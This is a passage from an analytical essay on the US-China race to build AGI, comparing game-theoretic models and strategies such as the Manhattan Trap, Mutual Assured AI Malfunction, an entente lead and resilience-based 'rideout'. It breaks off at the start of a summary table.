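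The INF Treaty's later history supports Mearsheimer's warning about later leaders. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after Washington accused Moscow of deploying a banned missile. But it had lasted more than thirty years, and the missiles the two sides destroyed were not rebuilt. Concessions that are physically hard to undo give some protection against a change of government.

### The Manhattan trap

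Aschenbrenner's argument for racing relies on the claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that claim but use it to argue against racing. Their title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended such a programme for AGI.

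Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that they think anyone who favours a race must make. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, capabilities would have to rise too fast for rivals to keep up, and superintelligence would have to undermine rivals' nuclear deterrents. The second is that states are rational, care most about survival and understand the military importance of superintelligence. A state that did not understand it would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

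If an American project could soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have reason to see the project as a threat to its survival. China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might race without this risk. China might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spend time on safety.

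Espionage makes the problem worse. If China can steal the results, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if China cannot steal them, it has more reason to attack. However, the evidence that a government would attack a nuclear power is weak. Katzke and Futerman cite an AI war game in which the countries that were behind regularly started direct military conflicts, but a real government would have to weigh the danger of American retaliation.

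**Loss of control.** Katzke and Futerman argue that the first assumption increases the danger of losing control of a superintelligence in two ways. First, a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic for its own makers if they lost control of it. Second, the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to adapt control methods that worked on weaker systems. Racing would add pressure to move people and money from safety work to making systems more capable. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

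A system that lets one state dominate all others would also let whoever runs it dominate the rest of that state. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Even without a coup, a race would force the government to develop the technology quickly, in secret and without public debate. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to defend. The argument is weaker for China, which has no liberal democracy to lose, although Chinese leaders might fear that a company or a rival faction would gain control of the system.

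Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In payoffs that fit their text, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in nine. So they think an agreement could work with imperfect verification, provided it covered only projects to build superintelligence.

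The large gap between 10 and 2 is an assumption, and a government that expected to control the system might well rank racing alone first. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand the military value of superintelligence, but their conclusion also depends on governments believing in its dangers. A leader may easily believe in the military value but not the dangers, particularly if the engineers say they can keep the system under control. Katzke and Futerman recognise part of this difficulty when they write that political will is a bigger obstacle than technical means.

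They also show that a government may race even if it believes in the danger. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system if the United States holds back, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. To change the decision, China would have to convince Washington that the chance of China building it was much lower than 20 per cent.

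### How the payoffs change, step by step

Katzke and Futerman go directly from their three dangers to a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters much. Here are their four tables in the payoff letters used earlier, with each change in bold.

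| Step | Race alone (T) | Joint restraint (R) | Joint race (P) | Restraint alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | **1** | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | **3** | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation lowers the risks | 3 | **5** | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first change lowers the value of a joint race from 2 to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if technical research makes AI do what its makers intend, as supporters of racing often say it will, this would remove only one of several dangers. A malicious group could still misuse obedient AI, and a frightened rival could still start a preventive war. Preventing these takes laws and agreements, which people can negotiate only so quickly. Racing also harms the technical research. Supporters often say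 this research advances fastest when researchers have the most capable models to study, but if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping.

This change makes a joint race worse without giving either side a reason to avoid it.

The second change lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. It might need a large lead, and a rival could steal the model to catch up or sabotage the project before it was complete. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might get far enough ahead but would be more likely to lose control of the AI. The two authors write that with this payoff, racing is no longer the dominant strategy,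 but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if it doesn't, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race.

Only the third change produces a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because governments that hold back together could also share safety research, agree on tests and check each other's compliance. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. A realist can fairly object that this step assumes much of what is in dispute, because joint restraint is worth 5 only if the cooperation works. A sceptic who expects it to fail will leave the value at 3.

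Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt without that step. They apply the extra danger from haste only when both countries race, although a country racing alone would also face some of it. If the first change had lowered T by 1 as well as P, the second would have lowered T to 2, below the payoff of 3 for joint restraint. Aschenbrenner would probably resist this change, since he thinks a country with a long lead can slow down and make its systems safe. The two sides disagree about how dangerous it is to race without a close competitor, which is a question about AI as much as about international politics.

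Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because racing encourages the rival to race and restraint discourages it. In mid-2025 they argued that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. But they also cited the American government's AI plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. If they are right about how rivals react, announcing a race makes each side less likely to believe that the other would hold back.

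## The case for keeping a lead and deterring the rival

Some strategists don't trust the rival enough to rely on an agreement, but also think the technology is too dangerous for an unlimited race. They have proposed getting ahead and then bargaining, threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, and preparing to survive whatever happens. Each plan would affect the rival's fear differently, which matters because a frightened rival may race harder or attack.

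### A lead to bargain with

In October 2024, almost two years before he called for a slower pace of development, Amodei published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of it is about what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and science, but it also proposes that democracies form a coalition, which he called an "entente", to gain a clear advantage in AI over autocracies. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped the remaining autocracies would eventually find that they were better off taking the same deal than competing.

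Amodei thought even a temporary advantage might be enough, but he didn't say how long it would have to last. Before the rival caught up, the coalition would need time to make its systems safe, turn them into military strength and goods worth sharing, and negotiate. If those steps took six, twelve and six months, one after another, the coalition would need a two-year lead, which is the upper end of what Aschenbrenner had in mind.

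In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr expects many advantages from advanced AI to take years to become tangible, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make new products. If he is right, a one-year lead in AI models could run out before it produced any military superiority. A shorter lead might be enough if AI began to speed up its own development and the gap widened, but the coalition would then have less time to learn how to control its systems.

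The lead must also be large enough to make the rival prefer the deal to racing. Suppose the rival values winning the race at 10, the deal at 4 and losing at 0. It should accept the deal if it thinks its chance of winning is below 40 per cent. But suppose it thinks the coalition is only 50 per cent likely to keep its word, and values a broken deal at 0. The offer is then worth 2, and the rival should accept only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 20 per cent. So a coalition that the rival distrusts needs a bigger lead. But a bigger lead also makes the coalition's promise harder to believe, since no authority could make a dominant coalition keep it.

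Such offers are still worth working on early. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to study when two states would keep to mutual restraint. As the states come to believe that AGI is near, they have less time to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment deters less. Only arrangements that tie what a state gets after AGI to how it behaved before may still deter cheating. One such arrangement could be a share of the benefits that a state would forfeit if it cheated. The RAND researchers recommend developing these arrangements before anyone needs them. However, their model concerns restraint by both sides, whereas Amodei's coalition would keep building while it asked its adversaries to stop competing.

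From Beijing, the plan looks like an attempt by hostile countries to become strong enough to dictate terms. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a vice president there, says that an American crash programme to build AGI makes perfect sense for someone focused on keeping the lead, but that it might spur China to race and so make the world less stable. He also worries that a moratorium could let China or another country get ahead. A critic in Current Affairs thought that Amodei had divided the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that anyone who knew some history might shudder at the word "entente", which Britain, France and Russia used for their alignment before the First World War.

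The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China, because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. This criticism is weaker against a coalition that would use part of its lead to make its systems safe, but only if the lead is long enough.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei's central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Such limits might reassure the coalition's own citizens, but they would do little to reassure a foreign government that expected to face the coalition's army. On balance, the plan therefore adds to the rival's fear. The offer to share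 is the part of the plan most likely to reduce that fear, but it has to be both generous and believable before the rival has fallen far behind.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Katzke and Futerman argued against an American superintelligence project partly because China might attack it. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 that the same danger could keep the peace. They had little faith in voluntary restraint. Hendrycks wrote in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his post introducing the paper, that industry pauses cannot change the fact that governments see AI as a means to military dominance.

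Their argument begins with a state close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, the system may threaten everyone's survival. A rival that foresees either outcome will try to stop the project, whether by covert sabotage, an open cyberattack or bombing. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the possible targets as foreign data centres and the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. If every major power can do this to every other, none of them gains by trying to dominate, because the others would wreck the attempt.

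Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes roughly how the great powers would behave, and they want governments to make it more stable. They combine it with efforts to keep AI out of terrorists' hands and to keep the United States competitive. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the same framework, calls for treating AI chips more like uranium, with tight records of where they go, and for expanding American cyberattack capabilities and surveillance of rival AI programmes.

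MAIM can work only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, know which projects would provoke an attack, and can credibly threaten a limited attack. Critics question all three conditions.

An article in the *Peace & Security* section of AI Frontiers argues that MAIM depends on nations observing one another's progress towards superintelligence, which is hard to do reliably. Satellite photographs can reveal a new data centre but not a better algorithm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to provide some of the missing information, and they propose inspections in which AI systems would check a rival's project without revealing its secrets.

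MAIM deters a bid for dominance only if the rival is likely enough to stop it in time. Suppose dominance would be worth 10 to a state, a failed bid would lose it 5, and q is the probability that its rival stops the bid. The expected value of bidding is 10(1 − q) − 5q, which is negative only if q is more than two-thirds. If dominance were worth 40, the rival would have to be able to stop more than eight bids in nine. MAIM depends on dominance being very valuable, because otherwise no rival would risk a war over it, but the more valuable dominance is, the more tempting it is to bid.

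The clearest candidate for a red line is what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research at high speed without human involvement. Mazarr doubts that there is any obvious threshold. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. A company could hand over its research to AI just as gradually.

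Without a clear line, a government has to act on a guess. Suppose that domination by a rival would do it 10 units of harm, and that an attack would certainly stop the project but provoke retaliation that does 4 units of harm. The government then expects less harm from attacking whenever it thinks the project is more than 40 per cent likely to lead to domination. If it attacked when its estimate was 50 per cent, about half the projects it attacked would not have led to domination, even if its estimates were accurate.

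Mazarr points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to do so is therefore not very credible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments start with smaller measures, agree on the steps of escalation in advance, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A threat to covertly sabotage a single training run is more credible than a threat to carry out a bombing campaign. But sabotage may delay a project by only a few weeks, and a victim who mistakes it for a software fault will not be deterred.

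Mazarr had already criticised the idea with two RAND colleagues. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) concluded that it could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects in near-paranoia. A state might also rush to build superintelligence because it could then perhaps block the attack. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and argues that if the winner's monopoly would last almost for ever, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system just to stop the other from launching first.

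Mazarr also considers the comparison with nuclear deterrence weak. Mutual assured destruction relied on each side's secure ability to retaliate, which Schelling had wanted, whereas MAIM would require both sides to be ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They argue that building superintelligence gives states a reason to fight, whether or not anyone adopts a deterrence doctrine. Capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger their survival. The right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence, but ignoring it would leave governments to improvise in a crisis.

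This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger of attack, but it doesn't show that rivals could see a project in time or recognise when to act. If they can't, a government may want to sabotage a rival's project but have no way of doing so that would deter anyone.

Under MAIM, a government that knows it can stop a rival's bid for dominance has less reason to make its own, which would ease the security dilemma. But it also has to fear that the rival will mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid and attack it. The reassurance outweighs this danger if each side can see clearly what the other is building, but not otherwise. China might also see American investment in cyberattacks and surveillance as preparation for sabotage during an ordinary commercial race.

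### Would a state really attack?

No government is known to have attacked a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence, so most of the evidence comes from games and models. Katzke and Futerman relied on a war game for their claim that countries which fall behind may attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the same pattern in a board game where teams play governments and AI companies. The teams playing companies tended to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally.

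RAND built a game called Breakwater to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. These results can suggest how a crisis might unfold, but they can't measure how likely a real government is to attack.

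Two other RAND projects suggest that the answer depends on what leaders believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government after an AGI appeared. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

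Both MAIM and Aschenbrenner's case for racing rest on these beliefs. Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders ought to know how powerful AI may become, but telling them could make a preventive attack more likely.

The models give MAIM mixed support. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, roughly the outcome that self-interested rivals settle into. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states will want to sabotage each other. But the rivals in Root's model carry out the sabotage, whereas in a working system of deterrence the threat is enough. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. When Root added the shared dangers of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other actors, conditions for cooperation could appear.

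Much of this research comes from RAND, where several of MAIM's critics work and have proposed strategies of their own.

### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to retaliate. A government that can do this doesn't have to launch its missiles in response to a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these change. An adversary would then gain less by attacking, and American progress could continue. Their goal is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

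They think much of the danger comes from the belief that the first state to reach AGI will dominate the world. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that seeing the contest as winner-takes-all distracts from how to keep it stable. Frelinger adds that governments are reacting to expectations about the future, which leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding and self-created fears.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but adds an explicit promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, so he also wants better intelligence on Chinese progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, keep spares, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks,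 engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control.

A government can take many of these steps without knowing whether its rival is honest, and most are useful even if the rival does nothing in return. They also threaten the rival less than a new offensive weapon would, since a better-protected power grid, for example, can't be used to attack.

Data centres are a harder case because MAIM works only if they stay vulnerable, whereas Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want to protect them. Schelling's argument for protecting missiles doesn't fully apply, because a protected missile only lets its owner hit back, while a protected superintelligence project might let its owner disarm everyone else. If China expected that, it would see American efforts to harden data centres as removing its last chance to stop the project, and it might attack before the work was finished.

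Mazarr answers that if progress comes in small, uneven steps, neither side will face a single moment of defeat. He thinks some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. He reports that, for now, Chinese experts also mostly see the competition as gradual. If both governments keep that view, resilience should reduce fear on both sides. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality and that a sudden breakthrough could change them.

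Resilience also doesn't stop the race. Frelinger and Mueller don't propose to restrict its pace, and if both countries follow Mazarr's advice not to fall decisively behind, each will keep responding to the other's progress. Developers would remain under pressure to cut short their safety work. Mazarr includes research on controlling AI in his programme, but a country that can survive an attack by China may still not survive losing control of its own most capable system.

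How well any of these strategies would work depends heavily on how suddenly AI advances, which nobody knows. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a RAND presentation, therefore warns against committing to any single plan too early or too late. He reviews seven typical strategies, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each relies on unresolved assumptions. He wants the United States to build up its advantage while keeping its choices open. That is sensible under uncertainty, but Chinese officials watching a larger American lead and better-protected data centres would have to guess what Washington would eventually choose.

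## Why rivals race even when both would prefer restraint

Two governments may both prefer joint restraint to a joint race and still end up racing. Racing may be the better choice for each whatever the rival does, or neither side may trust the other to hold back. Each may care about staying ahead of the other, or one may expect to be overtaken and have no way to hold the winner to its promises. A remedy for one of these problems may be useless for another. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treated the circumstances that explain cooperation as things governments can try to change.

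### When racing pays whatever the rival does

In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, two countries each get 3 if both hold back (R) and 1 if both race (P). If only one races, it gets 5 (T) and the other gets 0 (S). Racing therefore earns a country 2 more if its rival holds back and 1 more if its rival races, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose the two countries choose again every year, and each plans to hold back until the other races and then to race for ever. Let w be the weight that a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. It depends on the government's patience and on the chance that the contest continues. A government that values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, and thinks the contest is 80 per cent likely to continue, has a w of 0.72. Holding back is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds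 up to 3/(1 − w). Racing is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, because two governments that expect a race will still race every year.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated game with these payoffs. The first had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit for tat won both. It holds back in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod thought it did well partly because it never raced first, always retaliated and then forgave. But forgiveness also weakens the punishment for racing. A player who races once against tit for tat gets 5 and then 0 before restraint resumes, instead of 3 and 3, so w has to be at least two-thirds to deter it.

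Axelrod's players also saw each other's moves immediately. If a country can race for n years before its rival notices, the threat of a permanent race deters it only if wⁿ is at least 0.5. So w must be at least 0.71 if the racing stays hidden for two years, and 0.84 if it stays hidden for four.

Restraint is even harder to sustain when both sides know which round is the last. If it is the tenth, neither has a reason to hold back in it. Both will then race in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, so neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Axelrod's second tournament, the players didn't know how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan a betrayal for the final round.

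The prospect of a decisive win weakens the threat of punishment in another way. Suppose a country racing alone has a chance d of winning outright within the year, after which it gets 5 every year and its rival cannot retaliate. The threshold for w becomes 0.5/(1 − d). If d is 0.25, w must be at least 0.67, and if d is 0.5 or more, no amount of patience is enough.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the extreme case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, repeated interaction cannot keep the peace, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate later. Fearon doubted that this logic alone causes wars. European leaders who believed strongly in the advantage of striking first in July 1914 had already lived at peace for some time with the same weapons.

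Abraham and colleagues build the end of the game into a repeated version of their AGI model. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries earn something from ordinary progress. If it arrives, the game ends. Let G be the difference between the first country's prize and the second's, x the chance that a country holding back alone gets there first, and c the shared harm from haste. Let C, D and F be the interim returns from joint restraint, a joint race and racing alone. If any breach leads to a permanent race, restraint holds when

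c + (C − D)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)G + p(F − D).

For example, let G be 100, x 0.3 and c 5, with interim returns of 3, 1 and 5. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 7 and the right side 12, so restraint fails. If the chance is 20 per cent, the left side is 13 and the right side 7.2, so restraint holds. Two countries could therefore keep an agreement while AGI seemed distant, then break it as AGI seemed to get closer.

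The optimistic half of this result holds only if C is greater than D, meaning that restraint benefits the countries more than racing while both wait for AGI. That is doubtful if faster development also brings better products to sell. In the model, accelerating also doesn't change the chance that AGI arrives in each round. If racing brought AGI closer, there would be less time to punish a country that cheated, so the model probably makes restraint look easier than it is.

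Patience can also make a deal harder to reach. Fearon's later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), points out that states have to agree on a particular deal before they can enforce it. Suppose one possible agreement is worth 2 more a year to the United States than another, and the other is worth 2 more a year to China. Over time, the difference adds up to 4 if w is 0.5 and to 20 if w is 0.9. Governments that care more about the future can enforce a deal better, but each also has more reason to hold out for its preferred terms. In AI, the terms might be a freeze at present levels, which favours the leader, or a common cap, which favours the laggard.

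### When neither side trusts the other

Take again the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint pays when

q ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)) = 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

Suspicion can therefore start a race between two governments that both have these payoffs. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B would race whatever A did. The chance that B will hold back is then at most 60 per cent, which is too low for A to risk restraint, so A races. If B knows what A thinks, B races as well. Even if A's suspicion is only 20 per cent, A has to be at least 83 per cent sure that B would hold back if it were not set on racing, and B may doubt that A is that sure.

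Fearon thought that two states whose only problem was coordination, as in a pure stag hunt, should easily solve it by communicating. Schelling had suggested that in such cases each side's fear of a surprise attack could increase the other's, but the political scientist Robert Powell argued that this would not happen between rational adversaries.

Talk is less informative than Fearon's remark implies. With the numbers above, a country that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. Talks can still clear up misunderstandings about what counts as racing, but a suspicious government will also want evidence or a costly signal.

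Providing evidence of strength can weaken the side that provides it, as Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows. Most historians think that Japan's leaders would have compromised in 1904 if Russia had done so too. Russia underestimated the Japanese army, and Japan could not correct the mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. An AI company would have a similar problem if it revealed a new training method to prove how advanced it was.

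Abraham and colleagues think the United States and China would need common knowledge of the risks and ways to check each other's commitments. Common knowledge means that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Their model gives both countries the same information and perceptions, so it leaves out much of the suspicion that makes a real stag hunt difficult.

### When each side cares about the gap

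American officials who talk about keeping an edge over China are describing a relative gain. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) criticised scholars who believed that institutions could help states cooperate despite anarchy. He thought they had concentrated on cheating and neglected states' concern about relative gains. A state may refuse an agreement, even one that everyone would keep, because its partner would gain more and could later use that advantage against it.

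Subtracting a share k of the rival's payoff from each country's own shows how this changes the prisoner's dilemma. If k is 0, a country cares only about its own payoff, and if k is 1, it cares only about the gap between the two. The last column shows how much weight a country must put on the next round for the threat of a permanent race to keep it restrained.

| k | Race alone (T) | Joint restraint (R) | Joint race (P) | Restraint alone (S) | Weight needed |
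|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | None is enough |

At k = 1, joint restraint is no better than a joint race, since neither changes the gap.

Uneven agreements can fail even at lower values of k. Suppose a deal gives A 4 and B 2, while a joint race gives each side 1. If B cared only about its own payoff, it would accept the deal. At k = 0.5, the deal is worth 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 to B and a joint race is worth 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so B refuses.

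Powell and a third political scientist, Duncan Snidal, replied to Grieco in different ways. Powell thought that states that care only about their own long-run welfare might still worry about gaps if a rival could use its advantage to attack successfully. How much they worry should then depend on how much they would lose by fighting. According to an essay on the website E-International Relations, cooperation is feasible when states would lose enough by fighting to deter them from it, and prospects are bleak when they would lose little. In the table's terms, k depends on military conditions and isn't a fixed feature of states.

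Snidal accepted that relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states, but thought the effect weakens as the number of states grows. If state A gains 3 from a deal and state B gains 4, A falls behind B by 1. But if ten other states of similar size gain nothing, A moves ahead of all ten. He also thought relative gains matter much less unless the underlying game is already a prisoner's dilemma.

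In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco responded that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal gave a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

Snidal's point about numbers gives little reason for optimism about AI, because the most capable developers are concentrated in two countries, and he agreed with realists about the two-country case. Unlike a trade deal, an agreement to hold back also lets outsiders who keep racing catch up with its members.

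His point about the underlying game is stronger, but it depends on how much the countries prefer joint restraint. The stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 becomes a prisoner's dilemma once k exceeds 0.25. With Katzke and Futerman's much larger reward for joint restraint (10, against 2 for racing alone), k would have to exceed 0.8. Powell's reply is less reassuring. A decisive advantage would by definition let the leader easily coerce everyone else, so governments that expect one have good reason to watch how far apart they and their rivals are.

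### When one side expects to be overtaken

Fearon argued that because war is costly, there should always be a settlement that both governments would have preferred beforehand. He therefore denied that rational states can be in deadlock over whether to fight. His argument applies only partly to AI, because a technology race also produces useful things. Still, two countries that both prefer racing to a complete stop might prefer some third arrangement to either.

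One reason Fearon gives for states failing to reach such a settlement is a commitment problem, in which one side would later have a reason to break the deal. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 a year. Each values next year at 90 per cent of this year, so having all of it for ever is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 1. B has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20 per cent chance from next year, because A is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to B and 4 − 1 = 3 to A. Both would prefer a permanent split of 0.55 a year for B and 0.45 for A, which would be worth 5.5 and 4.5.

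The trouble comes next year, when a war will be worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to B. A can then cut B's share to 0.1 a year, and B will accept it. Even if A gave B everything this year to buy peace, B would get 1 now and the equivalent of 0.9 from all later years, or 1.9 in total. B does better by fighting at once. In Fearon's general condition, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the weight on next year, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c is B's cost of war. Here the left side is 0.32 and the right side 0.01.

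B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger. It does not distrust A's motives or expect A to attack, and each government understands the other perfectly. German leaders in 1914 had the same fear about Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but once it had grown stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon thought this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

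Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power were behind all three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon had described. In the example, if B's chance of winning fell only from 60 to 55 per cent, A's offer of everything this year would be worth 5.05 to B, enough for B to keep the peace.

In an AI race, the side that fears being overtaken might speed up its own project or sabotage its rival's instead of going to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It argues that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. That conclusion depends on power shifting suddenly enough, and Mazarr doubts that it would.

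The same problem explains why China might doubt the offer in Amodei's plan to share AI's benefits, even if the leaders who made it were sincere. Americans could object that if capability were capped, China might demand better terms once it had caught up.

### Leaders who answer to people at home

All of these calculations treat a country as one person. Fearon left domestic politics out on purpose, though he thought it very important in practice. The American political scientist Robert Putnam made it central to a 1988 article on diplomacy, which described negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government and also with the people at home who have to accept the result. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the agreements that would win enough support in a country, and a deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

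The burden of restraint could be placed on a scale from 0, where it all falls on the United States, to 100, where it all falls on China. If the president would accept anything above 40 and the Chinese leadership anything below 60, both would accept any split between those numbers. But a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US senators present. If more than a third of them reject anything below 65, no treaty that China would accept can pass, even though both leaders want one. China has no comparable vote, but its leaders still need officials and companies to carry out what they sign.

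Putnam noticed that a small win-set can also be an advantage. A president who can truthfully tell Beijing that the Senate would reject a proposal may get better terms. This gives both governments a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home, and if both do so, they may miss a deal that was possible.

Domestic pressure can also change a leader's own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose voters or party rivals would punish a leader for holding back, lowering the leader's payoff by 3. The leader's payoff from joint restraint then falls from 3 to 0, below the 1 from a joint race. The leader is now in deadlock, although the country is not. Heads of AI companies may be in a similar position if their investors would replace them for slowing down.

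### What talks, monitoring and power-sharing can do

| Reason for racing | Talks | Monitoring | Power-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
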